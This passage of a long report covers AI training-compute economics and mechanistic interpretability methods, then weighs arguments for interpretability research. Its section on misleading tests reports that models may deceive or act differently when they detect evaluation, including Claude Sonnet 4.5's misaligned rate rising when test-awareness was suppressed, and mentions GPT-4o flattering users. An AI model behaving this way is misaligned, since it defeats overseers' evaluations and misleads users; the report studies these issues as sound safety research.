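$$\text{training spending} \le \frac{\alpha \omega^2}{4\delta} \ln q$$

The right-hand side rises by only a fixed amount each time quality doubles, so spending that grows 3.6-fold a year will eventually exceed it, whatever the constants are.

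A laboratory could reply that ω and δ aren't constant. In the model, demand grows only when quality does, but real demand also grows as customers gradually discover a product and build it into their work. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to You. Spending can grow with the market while it expands that fast, but a market can't triple every year for long.

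A developer could also expect larger returns than Hao and Merrill's model allows. Sam Altman has claimed that the value of greater intelligence rises so steeply that he sees no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon. Hao and Merrill point out that Altman, as head of OpenAI, has an interest in saying so, and that the claim isn't well defined. But they acknowledge that their model excludes such returns, as well as the possibility that better AI models speed up research on their successors.

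Competition gives a laboratory another reason to spend more. A laboratory with rivals may lose existing customers if it falls behind, while a monopolist gains only the extra revenue from a better model. Competition also pushes prices down, which makes training less profitable for everyone. Each laboratory may therefore have good reason to keep up with the others even if the industry spends too much overall. Hao and Merrill leave competition to future work, so their model can't be used to estimate the size of this effect.

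### What better algorithms change

Better algorithms make a given level of capability cheaper every year, but the best models keep getting more expensive because frontier developers combine those algorithms with more compute. CNAS, a Washington think tank, expects this to leave a few companies at the frontier while their capabilities spread quickly to others.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of scale and technique. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and the models' scores y on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted

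$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{model}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures a company's own techniques (the "secret sauce"), and the model term captures the rest.

They found that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than small developers, and even models from the same company differed about 40-fold in efficiency. Among the major developers, the compute of the smallest model to score a modest 15 percent, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold.

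At the frontier, they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to training compute. This result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, the best model in their data. They use an outside estimate of its training compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is roughly 60 times Epoch AI's estimate. The table breaks down the improvement from Llama 2-70B to GPT-4.5 by source, first with their figure and then with Epoch AI's, leaving the rest of the fitted equation unchanged.

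| Source of improvement, in log-odds | Mertens and colleagues | With Epoch AI's compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's techniques | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | +0.1 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Compute still contributes the most to the improvement, but its share is about 60 percent instead of more than 100 percent. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose compute figures came from this source, and scale remained the main factor at the frontier. They left out reasoning models, so the study can't show how much recent progress came from new training methods.

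If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a slowdown in compute growth would have a smaller effect on overall progress. Effective compute, the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, now grows about 15-fold a year. If growth in physical compute fell from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold, about a quarter slower on a logarithmic scale. But developers test new algorithms with large experiments, so having less compute could slow algorithmic progress too.

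AI systems that do research might make up for slower growth in compute. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for more of the uncertainty than all his other inputs combined, and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of about ten. He also assumed that a shortage of compute for training or experiments wouldn't hold research back, so the model doesn't address the limit most relevant here.

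### An informal projection of model size

An informal 2026 projection from an online forum illustrates how these limits could affect model size. Its author estimated the power available for training each year, converted it into FLOP, and worked out which model would make the best use of that compute. All the figures, including those for past years, are one person's estimates.

| Year | Power for training | Training compute, FLOP | Active parameters | Total parameters |
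|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 MW | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.17 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 150 MW | 6 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 7.2 trillion |
| 2026 | 300 MW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 10²⁹ | 26 trillion | 790 trillion |
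| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

In one informal forecast, training compute grows about 4x a year until 2028 and 2.2x a year after that, passing Epoch AI's figure for 2030 about a year late. *Slowdown After 2028*, another informal forecast, also projects that growth in training compute will slow by a factor of three to four sometime between 2027 and 2029.

The entry for 2028 shows how the method works. With unlimited data, the best use of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be a model with 3.7 trillion active parameters, trained on 900 trillion tokens. The author assumes that only 200 trillion different tokens exist, 4.5 times too few. He makes up for this by training on the data about 2.1 times and making the model about 2.1 times larger, which gives 7.9 trillion active parameters. He also assumes 30 total parameters for every active one, which gives 240 trillion in total.

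That last assumption explains most of the jump from 30 trillion in 2027, when the ratio is still 8 to 1. With a ratio of 8 in 2028, the same method gives about 75 trillion. The higher ratio is plausible, since Kimi K3 has 27 total parameters for every active one and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 33. The author expects the largest models to reach it only in 2028, when he thinks server racks will have enough memory to run them at a reasonable speed. A delay in those racks would therefore reduce the projected total parameter count far more than it would reduce the training compute.

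## Experiments on explaining larger models

Researchers can now run explanation methods on frontier models, whereas in 2022 the most detailed such work covered a model with 117 million parameters. But a method that runs on a large model may explain little of what the model does, and its explanations may be plausible but wrong. Reports of progress often fail to separate these three issues. There is good evidence that the methods run at scale, little evidence that they explain most of any large model's behaviour, and mixed evidence that their explanations are true.

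It's hard to test whether larger models are harder to explain, because nobody seems to have produced equally good explanations of small and large models and compared the effort. The closest tests applied the same method to different models. Most of them belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal components and steps behind an output.

### Activation patching and a circuit in GPT-2

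A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer reads this list and adds to it. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and blocks called MLPs process each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's numbers into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

Activation patching shows which components matter for a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one relevant detail and records what every component outputs. The researcher then reruns the first prompt, replacing one component's output with its output from the second prompt. If the answer changes, that component carried information about the difference. It may have affected the answer directly or through later components. A refinement called path patching separates these two effects by replacing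 the output only along a chosen route through the model.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small predicts which name should end a sentence. In a typical example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the sentence should end with "Mary". The model scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 percent of such sentences. The team found that 26 of its 144 attention heads account for most of this ability. Some detect that John appears twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a final group, the name movers, attend less to John. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

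To test this account, Wang and colleagues switched off all the other heads by fixing their outputs at an average value. The gap between the two names' scores fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance. But they left the MLPs running, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The 87 percent therefore depends partly on components that the explanation doesn't cover.

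A stricter test compares the circuit with the whole model after removing the same heads from both. If the circuit is complete, both should get worse by the same amount. This happened when the team removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when the team searched for the worst case, it found sets of heads whose removal left the two score gaps 3.09 apart, almost the entire original gap. One reason is that the model has redundant heads, which took over when the team switched off all the name movers, so the score gap shrank by only 5 percent.

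A simpler circuit without these backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit, although it was easier to prove incomplete. Matching a model's output is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true.

The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names appear twice. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23 percent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

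They also did a preliminary study of GPT-2 medium, the next larger model. Again only a few heads directly affected the answer, but some of them didn't attend to the names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism. Much of the later work has stayed with GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task on that model, partly so that its findings can be compared with the known circuit.

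### Chinchilla, a model 600 times as large

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried the same kind of analysis on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They studied how it gives the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, a skill that researchers can't study in smaller models because those models lack it. On a standard test with four options, Chinchilla got 68 percent right, while a 7-billion-parameter version got 26 percent, about what guessing would give. The smaller version did slightly better when the team scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, so part of its problem was matching answers to letters.

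The basic methods worked on Chinchilla without much change. The model has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Of these, 45 components, less than 1 percent, accounted for 80 percent of the total direct contribution to choosing the correct letter. When the team inserted these components' outputs from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. By this measure, the circuit in the larger model was at least as compact as the one in GPT-2.

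Understanding what the components do was harder. The "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues found that three numbers were enough to describe what each head compares when it picks a letter. They guessed that these numbers encode a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels. When the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the three-number description recovered only a third to a half of the performance it should have. The explanation was partly true, and the team couldn't say exactly what the rest of the mechanism was.

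The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the team couldn't explain why. The circuit covers only the last steps and leaves out how Chinchilla identifies the correct answer, which is arguably the more important question. The team called the work labour-intensive and the results noisy and sometimes contradictory.

### Neuron explanations as models grow

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) replaced much of the human labour with GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. Bills's team ran 50,000 pieces of text through the model under study and picked the 20 that activated a given neuron most strongly. From these, GPT-4 generated a short description of what the neuron responds to. A second copy of GPT-4, given only the description, predicted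 the neuron's activity on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so a perfect explanation scores 1.

OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but most scored poorly. The average score in the tenth layer was 0.147, even on a test that included the texts that activated each neuron most strongly. Bills and colleagues found that scores rose slowly when a more capable model wrote the explanations, but dropped sharply as the explained model got larger.

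This is the most direct evidence that explanation gets harder with size, but the difficulty has several possible causes. Neurons in larger models may respond to more unrelated things, or to things that are harder to put into a sentence. The method could also be a poor fit for single neurons. When the team searched the tenth layer for combinations of neurons that were easy to explain, the average score rose to 0.718. The same layer can therefore seem hard or fairly easy to explain, depending on which units researchers choose.

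A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is true either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested whether each neuron responded to all the texts its explanation covered and to no others, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model used the concept. Even the explanations that GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

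### Human ratings of vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used human participants instead of a language model. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit in an image classifier and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. The study covered 767 units in nine models and collected over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people.

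Participants chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model, and neither model size nor the amount of training data meaningfully improved accuracy. They did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, a classifier from almost a decade earlier. The test images were the most extreme examples for each unit, which made the task easier, and accuracy fell sharply with less extreme images.

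The models had only 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, so the study can't show what happens at a thousand times that size. Zimmermann's group later replaced the human participants with an automatic score and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Units in more accurate models tended to be harder to interpret.

Zimmermann and colleagues had expected that scale might make networks easier to explain. A network with few neurons has to use each one for several purposes, while a larger network could give each concept its own neuron. Their results, like those of Bills and colleagues, suggest that networks don't use the extra neurons this way. Researchers therefore started looking for better units than neurons.

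### Sparse autoencoders

The most widely used alternative starts from the superposition hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular pattern across many neurons. Only a few concepts are relevant to any one token, so the patterns seldom interfere.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It's a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a small number of active features. For an activity vector x, such as the residual stream at one token, it computes how strongly each feature i is present, then adds up the features to rebuild the original:

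$$z_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The vector e_i detects the feature, d_i is the direction the feature adds, and c_i and b are adjustable constants. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Each z_i is multiplied by the length of d_i because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every z_i tiny and every d_i long. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

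The features have no labels when training ends. Researchers, or a language model they use, label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. They can then change the feature's strength while the model runs. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers raised the feature far above its normal level, Claude began claiming to be the bridge.

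### What autoencoders cost

Anthropic trained three autoencoders on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million features. About 65 percent of those features were never active on a sample of ten million tokens. The rest still left out much of the model's knowledge. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but Anthropic found features for only about 60 percent of them. The company thought finding every feature in every layer would probably take much more compute than training the model.

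OpenAI did similar work on GPT-4. Its autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens, according to Human or Not's *OpenAI's New LLM Exposes the Secrets of How AI Really Works*. OpenAI hasn't published the width of GPT-4's layers. If they are as wide as GPT-3's, at 12,288 numbers, each feature has two vectors of that length, for about 390 billion parameters in total. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes up to 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.45 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. Training an autoencoder for each of 96 layers, the number in GPT-3, would take 43 percent.

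The autoencoder was also far from a full description of that layer. When OpenAI replaced the layer's real activity with the autoencoder's version, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Google DeepMind covered smaller models more thoroughly. For Gemma Scope, released in 2024, it trained more than 400 autoencoders on its Gemma 2 models. They cover every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Training them took about 15 percent as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter model. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

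| Project | Model | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | one layer, up to 34 million features | not published |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | one layer, 16 million features | up to 0.45% of training compute (estimate) |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2, 2 to 27 billion parameters | all layers of the two smaller models | 15% of the 9-billion model's training compute, about 20 pebibytes of stored activity |
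| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | all layers | about 110 petabytes of stored data, over a trillion autoencoder parameters |

The storage figures are large because researchers record the model's activity once and reuse it for many autoencoders. Twenty pebibytes is about 22.5 petabytes, so storage rose almost fivefold between the two releases.

These projects differ too much to show whether the cost rises with model size, but a rough formula helps. A dense model with L layers of width d has about 12Ld² parameters. If D is the number of tokens used to train it, training takes about 72Ld²D operations. An autoencoder with n features, trained on T tokens, takes about 12ndT operations. For one autoencoder in every layer, the cost as a share of the model's own training compute is therefore

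$$\frac{12\,ndT \times L}{72\,L d^2 D} = \frac{n}{d} \times \frac{T}{6D}$$

If the number of features has to grow only as fast as the width of the layers, and T grows in step with D, the share stays the same as models get larger. But larger models know more facts, so they may need more features than that. If the number of features has to grow with the number of parameters, the share rises as models get wider and deeper. The boroughs for which no feature was found in Claude suggest that the number of features needed depends heavily on how much a model knows, but nobody has found an autoencoder size at which new features stop appearing in a large model.

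### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following the steps a model takes from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't show. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others.

Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that predicts the MLPs' outputs instead of rebuilding a layer's activity. Each of its sparse features reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. Researchers then run a prompt through the model with the transcoder in place of the MLPs. They copy the attention patterns from the original run and add correction terms wherever the transcoder's prediction is off, so that the final output matches the original model's exactly.

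With the attention patterns fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here a_s is how active the earlier feature is, and w is the total strength of the connections between the two features. A program removes features that contribute little, and a person groups similar ones and interprets the result. The last step is to change some of these features in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

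For example, Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step instead of recalling the answer directly.

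The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Even so, Anthropic said the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that a person needed a few hours to understand each graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. The published examples are mostly successes. The method also doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, because it copies their attention patterns from the original run.

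Longer outputs increase the work of explaining a model, even if models stop growing. A graph explains one output token, while a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. At three hours per graph, a person would need 3,000 hours to study every token of a 1,000-token answer. So researchers have to pick a few tokens that seem important, and may miss others that mattered more.

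### Negative results for autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simpler method on a practical task, detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. The simpler method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the residual stream with weights learned from labelled examples. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests it hadn't seen in training. Detectors built from a single autoencoder feature were clearly worse. Combining several features helped, but these detectors still did worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests.

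The team responded by making autoencoder research a lower priority, although DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. Autoencoders may still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, since a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept. But if autoencoders had found the model's own units of meaning, one would expect a feature for harmful requests to work about as well as a probe.

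Other tests raise doubts about whether the features belong to the model. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models whose parameters were still random. An automated scorer rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. An untrained model has learned nothing, so such scores may partly reflect patterns in the text. Also in 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, and only about 30 percent of the features matched.

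Models with known internal representations allow an even more direct test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites a report on a small model that plays the board game Othello. Earlier work had shown that the model tracks the board, and linear probes can read the state of each square. Sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features.

Despite these results, some autoencoder features have experimental support. In the Dallas example, the researchers changed the features and correctly predicted the resulting answer. Passing such a test supports a feature better than a convincing label alone, but most of the millions of published features have only a label.

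### Reading unspoken words in Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that doesn't need an autoencoder and applied it to some of its most capable models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a tool they call the Jacobian lens to look for internal activity that a model could put into words if asked.

The lens estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues average this effect over token positions and a thousand prompts:

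$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here h_{ℓ,t} is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t. Averaging removes whatever is specific to one context and leaves the general tendency to say certain words. To read a layer, the researchers multiply its activity by J and pass the result through the model's normal output step, which gives a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by J and works poorly in earlier layers.

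In one experiment, the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". In another experiment, Claude had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the team swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude said it had thought of rugby.

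The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so some link between its readings and the model's output is built in. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding comparison, splitting the model's full representation of a concept into the part the lens captures and the rest. The captured part made up only 6 to 7 percent of the variation. Swapping it moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest at the same strength. When the team also prevented the rest from influencing the captured part in later layers, the effect of swapping the rest fell to zero.

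This is good evidence that the small visible part controls what the model reports about itself. However, that part never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation in any layer's activity. With it suppressed, Claude could still write fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning. The lens's readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and its basic version can name only concepts that fit into a single token. The team calls the lens approximate and incomplete.

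Anthropic checked the main results on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Outsiders don't know these models' parameter counts, so they can't plot the results against size. In one test, larger models were better at holding a concept in mind when asked, which made the concept easier to find with the lens. Some kinds of explanation may therefore get easier as models improve.

Building the lens also takes little compute. Each backward pass gives one row of J for every layer, so each prompt needs one pass per dimension of the residual stream. With a width of 10,000 and prompts of 1,000 tokens, a thousand prompts would take about 0.02 percent of the operations in a training run on 20 trillion tokens. These figures are guesses, but the share would remain small even if they were several times too low.

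Outsiders have begun to examine Anthropic's study. They can't repeat the experiments on Claude itself, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the study, discussed it with one of its authors before publication, and Anthropic changed parts of it in response to their questions (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*).

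### Models designed for explanation

OpenAI has tried training models to be easier to explain. In a normal network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. In the weight-sparse models OpenAI presented in 2025, training sets nearly all connections to zero and keeps only the strongest, so each neuron has only a few inputs to examine. This differs from a mixture of experts, where the experts a token doesn't use still have all their connections.

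OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* compares sparse models with ordinary ones on simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text in computer code. The team deleted as much of each model as it could without losing the skill. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and some were small enough for a person to follow completely. Making the models both larger and sparser gave more capable models with simpler circuits, so size in itself didn't make these tasks harder to explain.

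OpenAI estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, for both training and inference. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and run little faster when most of the numbers are zero. Training compute is growing 5 times a year, so a developer who used sparse models would fall about three to four years behind. OpenAI's sparse models were also tiny, with at most tens of millions of non-zero connections, and it said that keeping larger ones interpretable remained a challenge. VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools* quotes OpenAI's view that mechanistic interpretability "has so far been less immediately useful" than reading a model's written reasoning.

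### Agents that do the explaining

If explaining larger models takes mainly human labour, AI agents could reduce the amount needed. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early example, MAIA, which studies units in vision models. It can search for images that activate a unit, generate or edit images, and use the results to plan another experiment. On artificial units with known functions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of an older automatic method, and slightly preferred them to explanations written by people.

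Agents also make it harder to tell whether an explanation is true. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 can describe the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, including the name movers and the other groups of heads, without running an experiment, because its training data included descriptions of it. GPT-5 lists the heads reported in earlier work but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic. An agent that appears to rediscover a famous circuit may only be reproducing its training data. A fair test needs unpublished circuits, but then researchers have no accepted answer to compare with the agent's.

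### Mixtures of experts and trillion-parameter models

Most of the methods above come from work on dense models, but the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. In these models, researchers can also see which experts the gating network chose for each token. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders reveal narrow, recognisable specialities in individual experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) likewise treats whole experts as the units to interpret.

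The same design creates practical problems. In Kimi K3, which uses 16 of 896 optional experts per token, an average expert processes one token in 56, so collecting a given amount of its activity takes 56 times as much text as in a dense layer. Patching may also become harder to interpret, because a small change in one layer can send a token to different experts in the next.

In 2025 Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, released sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. The autoencoders cover one of the model's 61 layers. No published study appears to have traced a full circuit through an open-weight model with a trillion parameters or more, such as Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, perhaps because few research groups have the hardware to do so.

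## Arguments for and against basic research on how models decide

Explaining most of what a frontier model does could take years and a lot of computing time, and even interpretability researchers disagree about whether to try.

Basic research here means trying to understand how models reach their outputs before deciding how to use that understanding. Chris Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, described his team's research at Anthropic as building a foundation. The team wanted to resolve superposition first and hoped that uses would follow. Applied interpretability starts from a practical task, such as catching misuse of a chatbot, and uses whatever internal information helps. Behavioural testing records how a model responds to chosen inputs, without examining its internals.

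*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls for a mathematical theory of training that predicts averages and totals, such as how error falls with scale, rather than individual decisions. It compares this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

### The alchemy dispute

In a December 2017 speech at a machine learning conference, Ali Rahimi compared the field to alchemy. He was accepting an award for a paper he had co-written ten years earlier. He said alchemists had made real advances in glassmaking and dyes, but their theories were wrong and science had to discard them. He found alchemy acceptable in a photo-sharing app, but not in healthcare or in systems that shape public debate.

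One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a popular step that rescales the numbers inside a network during training. Its inventors believed it worked by keeping each layer's inputs stable while earlier layers changed. He complained that people repeated this explanation without good evidence.

Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, replied that Rahimi's comparison was insulting and wrong. He noted that engineers had built telescopes before anyone had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because researchers had once neglected neural networks for over a decade, partly for lack of theory, even though the networks worked.

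In 2018, researchers at MIT tested the explanation that batch normalisation speeds up training by stabilising the inputs to each layer. They added noise after the rescaling step to make the inputs unstable again, and the networks still trained about as fast. Rahimi had been right to doubt the explanation, though LeCun could answer that the method had been useful all along.

LeCun's examples show that invention can come before theory, but they leave open how much theory adds afterwards. Simon and colleagues also use the steam engine as an example, and point out that thermodynamics went on to explain much more than engines. They concede that theory still has little influence on how people train networks day to day.

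### When tests mislead

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei argues that good behaviour in tests isn't reliable evidence that a model is safe. Training might produce a model that deceives people, and such a model would behave well whenever it expected a check. Testers therefore need evidence from inside the model. Amodei compares the usual tests to asking people whether they are terrorists.

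Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind (2025), describes a problem Anthropic had when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, but the model had also become better at noticing that it was in a test. Anthropic's researchers found the direction in its internal activity that went with this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. The direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of that increase. Nanda's team doubt this but consider it important to check.

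The example supports looking inside models, but it supports basic research less strongly. The method that worked was simple, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of effort. But the simple method relies on the earlier discovery that networks represent many concepts as directions.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who defends interpretability, concedes that it hasn't done much for safety so far. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he cites GPT-4o, which at one point began flattering users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it fail. He would still invest in interpretability, because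 he expects those tests to stop working as the stakes rise.

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that tested reliability can be enough in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and lithium's mechanism is still uncertain. Theories about mechanisms have also misled doctors. In the 1980s they gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. These drugs seemed sure to save lives, but a trial found that patients who took them were more likely to die. London concludes that doctors should ask for proof that an AI system is accurate in its intended use, but shouldn't insist on an explanation of how it works.

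This argument is persuasive for a fixed system with a narrow task, such as reading one kind of scan, but less so for a frontier model, which people use for tasks nobody tested and which developers replace within months. Unlike a drug in a trial, a model may also detect that it is being tested and act differently.

Even narrow systems can fail in ways that accuracy scores don't reveal. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of them, a readable set of rules, treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Patients with asthma had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care. Sending them home based on the prediction would have put them in danger. The neural network trained on the same records had probably learned the same pattern.

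### Reasons for the people affected

Another argument for this research is that institutions owe the people they judge an explanation. Someone who is refused a loan should be able to contest the decision. To do that, they need the actual reasons for it, so the lender has to know how its model decided. US law already requires lenders to give specific reasons when they reject an application. Amodei says such rules keep opaque models out of mortgage assessment altogether.

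However, an applicant needs reasons much simpler than a circuit. A lender can change one detail at a time, rerun the model, and report that the application would have succeeded with a higher income or less debt. This requires no knowledge of the model's internal steps, though it may miss the effects of several details acting together.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can read directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation of an opaque model is itself a simpler model. If it always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original, so the explanation must sometimes be wrong. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending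 about as accurately.

Rudin's argument works best for data that comes as a table of meaningful facts. Nobody has built a readable model that can write software or hold a conversation, and OpenAI's sparse models, the closest attempt, need at least 100 times as much compute. A simple explanation can also be exact for a limited range of inputs even if it fails elsewhere. Her advice still seems right for loans, because lenders can use a simpler model today instead of waiting for researchers to explain a frontier model.

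### Cheaper models and faster progress

Potts, like Simon and colleagues, also expects understanding to improve the models. If developers know why a design works, they can fix its flaws and get better results from the same compute. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made images of what each layer of a leading image classifier responded to. They saw that the first layer was missing some patterns and distorting others, so they made its filters smaller and got better results. Later, researchers found that image models were using the tokens for empty background as scratch space. Adding a few spare tokens for this purpose improved the models.

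Theory has also saved money. In 2022, a team from Microsoft and OpenAI worked out how the best training settings change as a network gets wider. They searched for good settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the search used 7 percent as much compute as the larger model's training run.

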